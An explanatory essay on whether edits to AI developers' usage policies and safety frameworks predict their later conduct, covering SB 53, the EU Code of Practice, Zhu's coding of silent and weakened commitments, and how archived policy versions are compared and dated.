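# Do edits to AI companies' policies predict what the companies do next?

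## What AI developers publish about their own conduct

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, publish rules on how people may use the models and how the companies themselves will test, secure and release them. They revise these rules, sometimes more than once a year. Journalists, watchdog groups and forecasters treat the revisions as early signs of what the companies will do. They expect a defence contract after a company deletes a ban on military use, or a riskier release after it loosens a promise to test models beforehand.

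How well an edit predicts what a developer does next depends first on which kind of document changed. Developers publish usage policies, safety frameworks, charters or statements of principle, and commitments made to governments. These differ in whom they bind, who can change them and what happens when someone breaks them.

### Usage policies and safety frameworks

A usage policy is a developer's set of rules for its customers. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) counted 127 distinct restrictions across the policies of 30 developers, on subjects including spam, malware, weapons and medical advice. Developers give these restrictions legal force by including them in their terms of service or a model's licence. A model card, the technical description that accompanies a model, may also list unsuitable uses, but it is not an enforceable contract.

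Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets rules for anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people who use its Claude models through another firm's software. A user who breaks the rules may get a warning or lose access. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, a total that may include bans for breaching its terms of service or regional restrictions.

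Only the developer can change its policy, and it can also waive parts of it for particular customers. Anthropic reserves the right to sign contracts with some government customers that tailor the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allow the company to grant chosen partners exceptions case by case. A customer can therefore receive permission for a prohibited use without any change to the public text. A prohibition also does not guarantee enforcement. Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, and that neither the EU's AI Act nor the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the US government require developers to enforce them.

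A safety framework is a set of rules that a developer writes for itself about models that could cause catastrophic harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. The developer typically defines a capability threshold, commits to testing whether a model has reached it, and names the safeguards that must be in place if it has. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for halting its development. All twelve include provisions for revision.

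Companies have used that provision freely. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found nine labelled versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and five of xAI's. Each company decides on its own revisions, and until 2026 a company that ignored its framework risked little more than criticism.

Edits to the two documents therefore mean different things. When a developer deletes a prohibition from its usage policy, it can openly accept more kinds of business, so the conduct to watch for is a sale that the old policy would have barred. Deleting a commitment from its safety framework releases the developer from a duty, and it might then skip a test or release a model it would once have held back.

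Tighter rules against training substitute models are weak evidence that a company has become more cautious. OpenAI's current usage policy has a section that bars customers from using its models to train substitutes for them. OpenAI gives a safety reason, that training on its outputs can transfer capabilities without the safeguards. But Klyman found that developers also use these policies to keep competitors out.

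### Charters and commitments to governments

A charter or statement of principle is broader and looser. OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. AGI means roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise binds the company, but the Charter doesn't specify who decides when the trigger has been met, or any penalty for ignoring the promise. OpenAI can also restate its principles when it likes, as it did in April 2026. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principles* (2026) compared the two texts and found much less emphasis on AGI in the new one.

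A principle can become a rule if another document adopts it. OpenAI published a set of principles for national security partnerships, arguing that democratic institutions, not a few private companies, should decide how governments use AI. Its usage policy now requires national security customers to follow the prohibitions in those principles, including one on mass domestic surveillance. Someone who tracked only the usage policy would have learned of these limits late.

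Commitments to governments are the only kind of text that a developer cannot rewrite alone. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a voluntary agreement to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR counted only twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one a year and a half after the summit, although nobody had edited the agreement. A company can edit its own account of how it keeps such commitments. Anthropic (2026) publishes one that covers the Seoul commitments and a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies, and last updated it in July.

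### Which revisions the law now touches

Two legal instruments now regulate how developers revise these texts, and both apply only to safety frameworks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, regulates revisions by "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The second instrument is the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

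| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions covered | Any "material modification" | Any update |
| What the developer must supply | The modified framework and a justification | The updated framework and a changelog of how and why it changed, with version number and date |
| Recipient | The public, on the developer's website | The EU's AI Office, without redactions |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after the update is confirmed |
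| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months |

Violating the California duty carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. The European Code is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories, and ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* records that Meta declined to sign. The AI Act binds signatories and non-signatories alike. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine a developer that breaches the Act up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical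 talks with the developer as the AI Office's first tool, so a missing changelog would not lead straight to a fine.

These duties leave gaps for anyone forecasting from edits. Neither instrument requires a list of the individual commitments that changed. Zhu's criticism centres on this omission, because a developer can give a good justification for changing its framework without identifying each promise it loosened. The European changelog must also cover "how" the framework changed, but a line such as "we made the safeguard requirements less prescriptive" would arguably meet that requirement. The California Legislature also left "material modification" undefined, so the developer first decides whether an edit counts.

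The public may never see the European changelog either. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*), signatories publish only a summary of their framework, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Anthropic has two documents that could count as its framework under SB 53. It treats its Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025, as the one that satisfies the law, and describes the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. On that reading, Anthropic can revise the Responsible Scaling Policy without having to publish a justification. A court might disagree, because the statute defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and both documents fit that definition.

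Both deadlines run from a change the developer has already made; in the Code, "confirmed" means that the update has received its internal approvals. Developers tend to post usage-policy edits before they take effect, because customers need notice. OpenAI posted its latest revision on 21 October 2026, to take effect on 20 November. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, the record of an automated monitoring service, shows that Anthropic's latest text was online by the same day, three weeks before it took effect. Outsiders can therefore read a usage-policy edit before it applies to anyone, but may first see a framework edit a month after it is made. No comparable duty covers usage policies, which contain the clauses on military work and surveillance. SB 53 requires only that a developer list its general restrictions on use when it releases a new model.

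The most important provision of SB 53 for forecasting may be the requirement that large developers comply with their own frameworks and not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. Before 2026, a company could depart from its framework without changing the text. Now it has a reason to amend the text first, so a loosened commitment should be a better warning than it used to be. The yearly reviews make edits less predictive, since they produce edits on a schedule whether or not the company plans anything new.

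### The question and its five premises

An edit helps predict a company's conduct if it changes the probability of a specified later act by a specified date. Suppose a developer deletes a ban on weapons work in March. A suitable act would be signing a contract with a defence ministry by 31 December, because people can agree on whether that happened more easily than on whether the company has become less careful. Let A be the signing of that contract by that date, E the edit, and K everything else the public knows. The edit is informative to the extent that P(A | E, K), the probability of A given both E and K, differs from P(A | K), the probability of A given K alone.

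The edit need not cause the contract, since both may result from one earlier decision inside the company. A contract in October also would not show that the edit was informative, because P(A | K) may already have been high.

The step from edit to forecast rests on five premises, and it fails if any one of them does.

1. Someone outside the company sees the edit and reads it correctly. This is harder than it sounds if the reader relies on the company's own account of what it changed. When Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a revision, it offered a summary of "some of the changes", and Zhu estimates that developers' accounts fail to identify 64 percent of material changes to safety frameworks on a strict count.

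2. The text governs the company's decisions or reveals them. It governs them if staff must follow it. It reveals them if, say, the lawyers who redraft a clause know what the sales team is negotiating. A private contract can defeat both. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, an account of its deal to supply AI to the Pentagon for classified work, the company criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies as safeguards in such deployments. If OpenAI is right about that, the public policy is a poor guide to conduct in the very field where people watch it most closely.

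3. The edit comes before the conduct. A company may also edit its policy on the day it announces a deal, or months later to bring the text into line with what it already does. A late edit can still expose conduct that outsiders had not heard about, but that is detection and not prediction.

4. The edit is likelier if the conduct is coming than if it is not. The ratio of those two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the edit should count. Many edits would happen in either case. OpenAI's changelog runs to fourteen entries since February 2021, and one of them reads, in full, "Simplified copywriting and article writing/editing guidelines."

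5. The edit adds something to what is already public. By OpenAI's own description, its October 2026 revision incorporated "existing national security principles". A forecaster who had read those principles had already taken most of that information into account, and should have moved only on what was new, such as the approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses.

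## When a rewording changes a commitment

An edit can only predict what a developer does next if it changes what the developer has committed to do, and many edits just fix a cross-reference or rephrase a sentence. In a September 2026 study, Zhu set out rules for separating these from edits that change a commitment.

Zhu defines a change as material if it alters at least one of six things about a commitment: its scope, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how strong the obligation is, how much is disclosed, or what happens as a consequence of a result. An invented commitment might read, "We will have an outside laboratory test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, publish the results, and withhold any model that fails." Each edit below weakens it in only one respect.

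| Dimension | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | every new model | every new flagship model |
| Threshold or trigger | before release | within 90 days of release |
| Actor | an outside laboratory | our safety team |
| Obligation strength | will | intend to |
| Disclosure | publish the results | send the results to regulators |
| Consequence | withhold any model that fails | add safeguards to any model that fails |

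Zhu grades the strength of an obligation on a four-level scale. The top level includes "must", "will" and "commit to", followed by "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". Plain descriptions such as "we test every model" belong at the top level because, in a policy, they describe a standing practice that readers may hold the company to. One developer lowered its commitment to update a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) by two levels when it changed "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

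Zhu considered using the ladder alone but rejected it, because most of the material changes were to scope, actor or consequence, and a reader looking only for softened verbs would miss them. Counting every textual difference, on the other hand, would overstate the number of material changes. Anthropic's redline between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy marks 15 altered passages. Six are editorial, and the other nine amount to five material changes.

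### Weakened, removed, relocated or added

To classify changes, Zhu looked in the new version for a passage covering the same matter as each commitment in the old one. If there is one, the commitment is retained if none of the six dimensions changed, and strengthened or weakened if any did, depending on the direction. If there isn't, the commitment is relocated if it still appears in a companion document or a section of non-binding recommendations, and removed otherwise. A commitment in the new version with no counterpart in the old one is an addition.

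Zhu counts relocated commitments together with weakened and removed ones, which is debatable. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0, it took out its commitments on security audits. A vaguer version of them remains in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California law. A vaguer commitment backed by a legal penalty may well constrain a company more than a precise one with no penalty. Zhu found only eight relocations, so the choice has little effect on the totals.

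Edits to lists are harder to classify. Suppose a developer promises to test for "catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons" and later deletes "cyberattacks". Lawyers normally read "including" as introducing a non-exhaustive list, so the developer could argue that the promise still covers cyberattacks. Zhu treats the deletion as material anyway, because even a non-exhaustive list guarantees coverage of the items it names, and the deletion removes that guarantee. If the developer had written "for example" instead, Zhu would have treated the items as illustrations and their deletion as immaterial, because the rule they illustrate would still stand.

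This is a sensible convention, but it makes the results depend heavily on drafting habits. A company that usually introduces its lists with "such as" can drop items all year without any of the edits counting as material. Edits can also change the connecting word itself, as when Meta replaced "i.e." with "e.g." in a definition. That turned an exhaustive list into a list of examples, and Zhu judged it immaterial.

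Some edits loosen a commitment in one way and tighten it in another. Meta changed its rule for models it rates as high-risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but it also began to require strong evidence that the mitigations withstand attack. Zhu codes every such change as a weakening and flags it as mixed. This keeps the coding consistent but biases the totals towards weakening, so the coding rule needs checking before anyone relies on the totals.

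### How much developers leave out of their own accounts

Seven of the twelve developers with published frameworks had issued more than one version, which gave Zhu nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments, including additions, across twelve of those pairs. Five of the seven pairs left out were Anthropic revisions with a published redline, which shows every change to the text.

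For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's revision account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account mentions the commitment, or a recognisable class of commitments, without the direction or substance of the change, the change is partially announced. For example, Microsoft's framework used to require a discussion of possible improvements every six months and now requires one at least every twelve months. Its changelog has a line about "adjusting the update cadence", so a reader can't tell whether reviews became more or less frequent. If the account mentions neither the commitment nor its class, the change is silent. General remarks about "refined processes" don't count as a mention.

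Write M for the number of material changes in a revision, P for those partially announced and S for those not mentioned at all. Zhu defines two silent revision rates:

- strict rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient rate = S / M

The strict rate counts a vague mention as no mention, while the lenient rate counts it as a mention. The difference between them, P / M, is the share of changes that the developer mentioned only vaguely.

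xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so neither rate can be calculated for it. The other eight pairs contain 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and left out 118. The strict rate is therefore 252/392, or 64 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 59 to 69. The lenient rate is 118/392, or 30 percent. By pair, the strict rate runs from 48 percent for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86 percent for Microsoft's.

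These rates depend on how finely the coder divides the text. Splitting one commitment into three makes unannounced changes look more common if the developer described the change in a single general line. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of commitments, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

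Longer explanations do not make silent changes much less common. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, yet 67 percent of the material changes were still silent on the strict reading. Silent changes were slightly less common in revisions with itemised changelogs (61 percent) than in revisions explained in prose (70 percent), but with eight pairs the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The share of silent changes was more closely related to the number of separate items a developer listed (rank correlation −0.58) than to the number of words (−0.24), though eight pairs are too few to establish that either.

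For the revision from 3.0 to 3.1, Anthropic published a redline and two short prose accounts. Zhu found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the prose accounts omitted two of them on the strict reading. But a redline does not label which changes weaken a commitment, so readers have to work that out themselves.

### Which way the changes run

Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The figure doesn't depend on any one company, since leaving out each developer in turn gives between 67 and 78 percent. Most changes still fall in this group however the 54 mixed cases are treated. The share is 70 percent if they are excluded and about 58 percent if they all count as strengthening.

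However, the 75 percent excludes the 173 additions. Developers mostly make frameworks stricter by adding to them, so counting only changes to existing commitments misses much of the strengthening. With additions included, weakenings are about 48 percent of all material changes. That figure is flawed too, because a new clause can be trivial and a third of the additions came from a single rewrite by Meta. It is fair to read Zhu's data as showing that developers loosen three in four of the existing commitments they change, but not that three-quarters of all framework changes make frameworks weaker.

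All twelve revisions weakened at least one commitment, so someone who treated any weakening as a sign of riskier conduct would have issued a warning every time. Among revisions, the presence of a weakening therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, which means it does little to help predict whether riskier conduct will follow.

Zhu also found that weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings, but only if a vague, partial announcement counts as silent. On that strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings (70 percent) and 28 of 54 strengthenings (52 percent) were silent, an odds ratio of 2.12 (p = 0.022). On the lenient reading, which counts only changes that developers left out altogether, the shares were 33 and 30 percent (p = 0.74). Developers gave only a partial announcement for 37 percent of weakenings and 22 percent of strengthenings. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, since the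 people who write changelogs may simply want to promote what is new.

Even the strict result is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the test treats changes as independent when those in the same revision share a drafting team and a changelog. Zhu raises the same objection to this test when comparing prose accounts with itemised ones, and relies there on a test that allows for the grouping. It is somewhat reassuring that weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs. But the margin in one of the seven was two percentage points, and several pairs had only two or four strengthenings.

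### How reliable the coding is

One of Anthropic's Claude models first coded all 710 rows, following a codebook Zhu had written. For each row, it quoted both versions and gave a reason for its codes. A check of 2,130 quoted fields against the documents confirmed that the quotations were accurate but did not test whether the codes were right. Zhu then reviewed 244 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 produced one correction.

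Three runs of the same model recoded everything without seeing the earlier codes. At least one run disagreed with Zhu on 249 rows, so Zhu re-examined those rows, had new instances of the model code them blind, and settled the remaining disagreements by checking the texts. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent, but the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, mostly because Zhu reclassified changes from silent to partially announced. The lenient rate depends heavily on how specific a mention must be before it counts, so a forecaster should not rely on the exact figure.

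As a last check, two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The two models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material (0.94 and 1.00) and on what happened to the commitment (0.92 for both). They agreed less on whether the developer had announced the change (0.59 and 0.60), falling below the 0.667 that Krippendorff sets as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced, the distinction that accounts for the extra changes in the strict rate. The strict rates on the sample were 52 and 55 percent under the models' codes and 58 percent under Zhu's, so the finding holds to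 within a few points.

Zhu was the only human coder. The model coders all come from one company, and two of the twelve pairs came from that company's framework. The models also all used a codebook whose author believed the hypothesis being tested, so their agreement could reflect a shared mistake. Zhu has released the coding materials so that others can repeat the coding.

The study also has no comparison group. Nobody has measured silent revision in other fields, such as bank risk policies, so 64 percent might be ordinary. Zhu's data covers only the text of policies, so it can show that a developer dropped a testing commitment without mentioning it, but not whether the developer then skipped the test.

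### Anthropic's October 2026 usage policy, clause by clause

Anthropic posted its new usage policy on 8 October 2026, to take effect on 12 November. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as "intended to clarify existing rules". Zhu's categories can be used to test that description, but Zhu coded only what developers promise about their own conduct, so the definition of a weakening has to be adjusted. In a usage policy, it is an edit that lets customers do more than before.

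*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the old and new wording of several clauses. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) goes through the changes by subject for companies that build on Claude. The classifications below apply Zhu's categories to the main changes.

| Change | Classification | Dimension | Could it be a clarification? |
|---|---|---|---|
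| Ban on personalised vote and campaign targeting deleted | Removal | Scope | No |
| Automatically generated content for publication leaves the high-risk list | Removal | Scope | No |
| High-risk list rewritten, from seven broad categories to 11 named areas | Mixed | Scope | In part |
| Anthropic may act when it suspects a violation, not only when it learns of one; warnings added | Mixed | Threshold, consequence | No |
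| Safety controls for hardware that Claude operates | Addition | New rule | No |
| Ban on sustained and needless abuse of the models | Addition | New rule | No |
| Deception rules gathered into one section | Retained | None | Yes |
| Manipulating the sources behind search and AI answers now banned by name | Strengthening | Scope | Yes |
| Weapons ban now names targeting and fire-control software, and arming drones | Strengthening | Scope | Yes |
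| Surveillance ban now names analysis of data already collected | Strengthening | Scope | Yes |

The last column depends on how Anthropic words its lists of prohibitions. Each list opens with "This includes using our products or services to", so every item falls under Zhu's rule for "including". When the company adds an item, it can fairly say that the general heading already covered the conduct. Fire-control software, for example, was presumably never permitted under the heading "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons". Deleting an item is different, because customers no longer face an express ban on that conduct.

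Anthropic's description therefore holds up best for the edits that strengthen its policy. The company says it had already banned networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites, under rules scattered across several sections, and had caught state media outlets and commercial firms using Claude to run them. By that account, the new wording responds to past misuse, so it is poor evidence of what Anthropic will do next, even though the newly named items would count as material under Zhu's rules.

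The hardware rules are new in substance, and Anthropic announced them as new. A customer that lets Claude steer a vehicle or move a robot arm near people, without a human approving each action, must have a qualified person who can watch and stop the machine. The machine must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. Something other than the model must enforce limits on speed, force or dose. These rules restrict customers, but they also suggest that Anthropic expects more of them to connect Claude to machinery, so an added rule, like a deleted one, can point to a new line of business.

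A single label can describe a rewritten clause poorly, as it does with the high-risk list. The list names the uses in which a qualified human must review Claude's recommendation and the person affected must be told about the AI. In 2025 Anthropic announced that these duties applied only to output that reaches consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The new list covers anyone who uses Claude for a recommendation in a named area, including employers' decisions about hiring, shifts and pay. That looks like a wider duty for employers. But as Rijo points out, the list no longer includes automatically generated content for publication, which used to need review and disclosure. A coder who treats the list as one commitment would have to record a weakening under Zhu's rule for mixed changes, while one who treats each area as a separate commitment would record a removal and probably several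 strengthenings. Someone forecasting how a newspaper or a recruitment firm will use Claude needs the separate records.

The enforcement sentence is one of the few in the policy about Anthropic's own conduct. The company used to reserve the right to restrict or end a customer's access "if we learn" of a violation. The new version says "if we suspect" and adds warnings and limits to the list of responses. Anthropic can therefore act on less evidence and respond more mildly than before. Both versions say "may", so it is no more obliged to act. Zhu's rule would again classify the change as a weakening, but that label fits poorly because the change mainly gives the company more freedom to act against its customers.

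Deleting the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" is the edit that fits worst with the description of the update as clarification. Until 2025 Anthropic prohibited all lobbying and campaign content. That year it narrowed the prohibition to deceptive or disruptive uses but expressly kept the ban on voter targeting. The update removes that ban, along with the words "or Engage in Targeted Campaign Activities" from the section's heading. Customers are still prohibited from tracking people's online activities or associations without consent, which could apply to a campaign that builds profiles covertly. A coder might treat that rule as a surviving counterpart and record a weakening instead of a removal, but customers are allowed to do more than before in either case.

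Readers interpreted the election edits in opposite ways. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, reported that Anthropic was "tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms", while Cornelißen listed the end of the blanket targeting ban. Both readings have some basis, since Anthropic also spelled out its ban on content that falsely appears to come from candidates, election authorities or news outlets. Even if deleting the targeting ban loosened the policy, Anthropic did not do it silently. Its announcement included a section headed "Refocusing our elections section", though that heading did not make clear whether the rules had become stricter or looser.

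The new policy took effect nine days after the midterm elections on 3 November, so the targeting ban stayed in force throughout the campaign. Any use of Claude that the deletion permits could only appear in a later election.

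## How edits are found and dated

Developers often post a new version of a policy at the same address as the old one, so finding the edits requires a saved copy of the old version. The main public source of these copies is the Wayback Machine, where the nonprofit Internet Archive stores web pages with the time it captured them. Fourteen of the documents in Zhu's collection of safety frameworks and related texts came from there.

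### From captures to a list of edits

The first step is to find every web address the document has had. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) traced the privacy documents of 11 AI developers in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*. OpenAI had moved its privacy policy to a different part of its website, so searching only the current address would have missed the earlier versions. The researchers found the old address in the Internet Archive's map of the site. They didn't cover usage policies, but the same steps would work for them.

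The next step is to list the captures using the Archive's index, which gives each one's address, server status code, digest (a short code computed from the content) and time to the second. Captures with the same digest have the same content, so only those with different digests need comparing. But if the server was forwarding visitors to another address, matching digests show only that the forwarding stayed the same, and the text at the other address could have changed. *Compare two versions of a website*, a tutorial on the index, lists six captures like this from May to December 2018, all with the same digest and status code 302, which indicates forwarding.

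Tao and colleagues retried each failed page download up to three times and discarded the files that still failed, since an error page saved as a policy would look as if the developer had deleted the whole text. Each page should also be dated by the capture's own timestamp, not the date requested, because the Wayback Machine returns the closest capture, which may come from well before or after the requested date (Internet Archive, *Wayback Machine APIs*, 2013).

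The analyst then strips out menus, footers, cookie banners and formatting, leaving only the policy. The raw page is worth keeping too. Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks the terms of online services, stores the original of each page it fetches, according to its *Main concepts*. If its rule for selecting the text is wrong, volunteers can correct the rule and extract the text again from the original.

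To align the sentences, Tao and colleagues first set aside those identical in both versions. They paired each remaining old sentence with the most similar new one not yet taken, and called the pair a modification if its similarity score was above 0.5. They counted unmatched old sentences as deletions and unmatched new ones as additions. This gave 3,463 edits, most of them additions.

The score runs from 0 to 1 and equals 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both sentences. People still have to read the pairs because the score does not measure meaning. "We will release the model." and "We will not release the model." score 52/56, or 0.93, although they mean the opposite. A promise that a developer has thoroughly reworded might score below 0.5 and show up as a deletion and an unrelated addition.

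Scoring whole documents in this way hides small edits. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2018), a study of how policies changed around the EU's data protection law, counted a change as significant only if the two texts were at most 95 percent similar. If the same formula were applied to words, a company could delete 285 words from a 3,000-word policy and the change would not count as significant. The rule suited a study of large rewrites, but it would miss the deletion of a ban on weapons work.

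Finally, the analyst computes a hash of each file, a string of characters that in practice no other file shares. Zhu published a SHA-256 hash for every document retrieved, so others can check that they have the same file. A new hash shows that a file has changed but not whether the change matters, because adding a comma alters the hash as thoroughly as deleting a prohibition. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a new hash and two modified sentences in OpenAI's usage policy between June and July 2026. The only difference was that four straight apostrophes had become curly, and the service's summary correctly reported no material change. The software had treated a whole list of prohibited uses, plus several changelog entries, as one sentence. It would still have counted one modified sentence there if OpenAI had deleted "national security" from the list.

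### How a program finds the shortest set of edits

Take two invented sentences:

- Old: We test every new model before release.
- New: We test every new flagship model after release.

Comparison programs generally look for the fewest word deletions and insertions that turn the old sentence into the new one. Deleting all seven old words and inserting all eight new ones would take fifteen edits. Finding the fewest is equivalent to finding the longest series of words that appears in both sentences in the same order, with or without other words in between. Here that series is "We test every new model release", which has six words. Every other word requires an edit, so the program deletes "before" and inserts "flagship" and "after". If the sentences have N and M words and the longest shared series has L, the smallest number of edits is D = N + M − 2L, which here is 7 + 8 − 12 = 3.

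In *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations*, Myers (1986) turned the search into finding a path across a grid. The old sentence runs along the top of the grid and the new one down the side. A step to the right deletes an old word, and a step down inserts a new one. A diagonal step is allowed only where the two words match, and it doesn't count as an edit. The program starts in the top left corner and follows the diagonal steps through "We test every new". It then tries all paths with one edit, then with two, keeping only the furthest point reached on each diagonal. With three edits it reaches the bottom right corner and stops. The running time grows at worst in proportion to the combined length of the texts multiplied by D, the number of edits, so the method is fast when two versions are similar.

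The shortest set of edits may not be the most informative. Changing "before" to "after" counts as two edits, the same as correcting a misspelt word, and a paragraph moved to another section shows up as a deletion and an insertion. Some programs don't look for the shortest set. Python's *difflib*, which Tao and colleagues used to score similarity, instead tends to produce matches that "look right" to people, according to its documentation. Trackers that use different programs can therefore report different numbers of edits for the same revision, so forecasters can't reliably compare their counts.

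### When an edit could have happened

A capture shows that a text was online at a certain time, but not when the developer posted it. The edit happened after the last capture with the old wording and no later than the first capture with the new wording, and a careful record gives both times.

If a is 3 March, b is 28 March, and the developer signs a defence contract on 20 March, the edit could have come before or after the contract. It is certain to be a leading edit only if b falls before the signing, or a lagging one only if a falls after it. Tao and colleagues found that developers often update their privacy policies alongside product launches, so such overlaps are likely to be common.

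The interval in which an edit could have happened depends on how often someone captures the page. Amos, Acar and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Policies over Time*, collected over a million policies from the Wayback Machine, taking one capture for each half of the year, so two neighbouring captures could be almost a year apart. That was good enough for studying trends over two decades, but it can be too wide to show whether an edit came before a contract. A tracker that checks twice a day narrows the interval to about twelve hours.

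The dates that developers and researchers attach to files also need checking. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind added a page to say that a link had been corrected on 21 March 2025. Zhu labels the resulting file 28 March, so using the label as the date of the edit would place the edit a week late.

### Files replaced under the same version number

Developers replaced nine files in Zhu's collection, including the Google DeepMind file, at the same address or under the same version label, without giving the new text a new identifier. As a result, two people could cite "version 2.0" after reading different documents.

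Meta made the most important of these replacements. Version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework is dated 3 February 2025. By 28 March, Meta had replaced the file with a different text, also labelled version 1.1, and published no account of the change. The new text dropped the words "most advanced" and "match or" from the statement of scope. The framework had covered models that match or exceed the capabilities of the frontier, and now it covered only those that exceed them. The narrower scope weakens every commitment in the document.

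Meta also reworded the condition under which it would withhold a model, replacing "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario", and Zhu counts that as material too. Zhu judged the five other changes in the new version immaterial.

The other eight replacements contain nothing that Zhu considers material:

| Document | Zhu's date for the later file | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Magic, AGI Readiness Policy 1.0 | 20 July 2024 | Updated the baseline scores behind a trigger, but not the trigger |
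| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0 | 1 November 2024 | Added a link to version 1.0 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | 13 February 2025 | Corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework 1 | 26 February 2025 | Repaired garbled text, such as "lor" for "low or" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | 28 March 2025 | Added the page about the corrected link |
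| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.1 | 2 April 2025 | Dropped the changelog from the table of contents |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | 11 June 2025 | Changed punctuation and removed a duplicated passage |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | 22 August 2025 | Deleted "AISI" from the organisations that had helped choose topics for a biological-weapons filter |

Zhu's main text counts two of the nine replacements as material, but the appendix puts both material passages in Meta's file. The more accurate count is one of nine files, or two of 16 changed passages. Flagging every hash change would have produced eight false alarms out of nine, but it would have caught Meta's edit, which a list of version numbers could not. Zhu's silent revision rate excludes these replacements because it compares only versions with different labels.

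The xAI deletion could be more informative than its coding suggests. Zhu presumably didn't treat the edit as a change to a commitment because the sentence described past work. But AISI usually stands for a government AI safety or security institute, and someone who wants to know whether xAI works with such institutes might still ask why xAI removed the name two days after publication.

### The trackers

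Several organisations track policies continuously, so others don't have to reconstruct their history afterwards. Open Terms Archive is an open-source project that relies partly on volunteers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs a dashboard called Watchtower. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it covers both changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has built a Transparency Hub for company policies in general (ASML, 2026). ConductAtlas is a business, and its entry in the table is based on its own descriptions in *AI & SaaS intelligence* and *AI governance observatory*.

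| Tracker | Method | Coverage | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Terms Archive | Fetches pages twice a day and records a version when the cleaned text changes | 12 generative AI services and 56 documents, since 11 November 2025 | Open-source software, public data |
| Watchtower | Logs edits and publishes written analyses, sometimes after questioning the company | Safety policies of the major AI companies | Public dashboard |
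| Transparency Hub | Downloads updated policies automatically and uses AI to check the quality of captures | Policies of many platforms | Public website with search and comparison |
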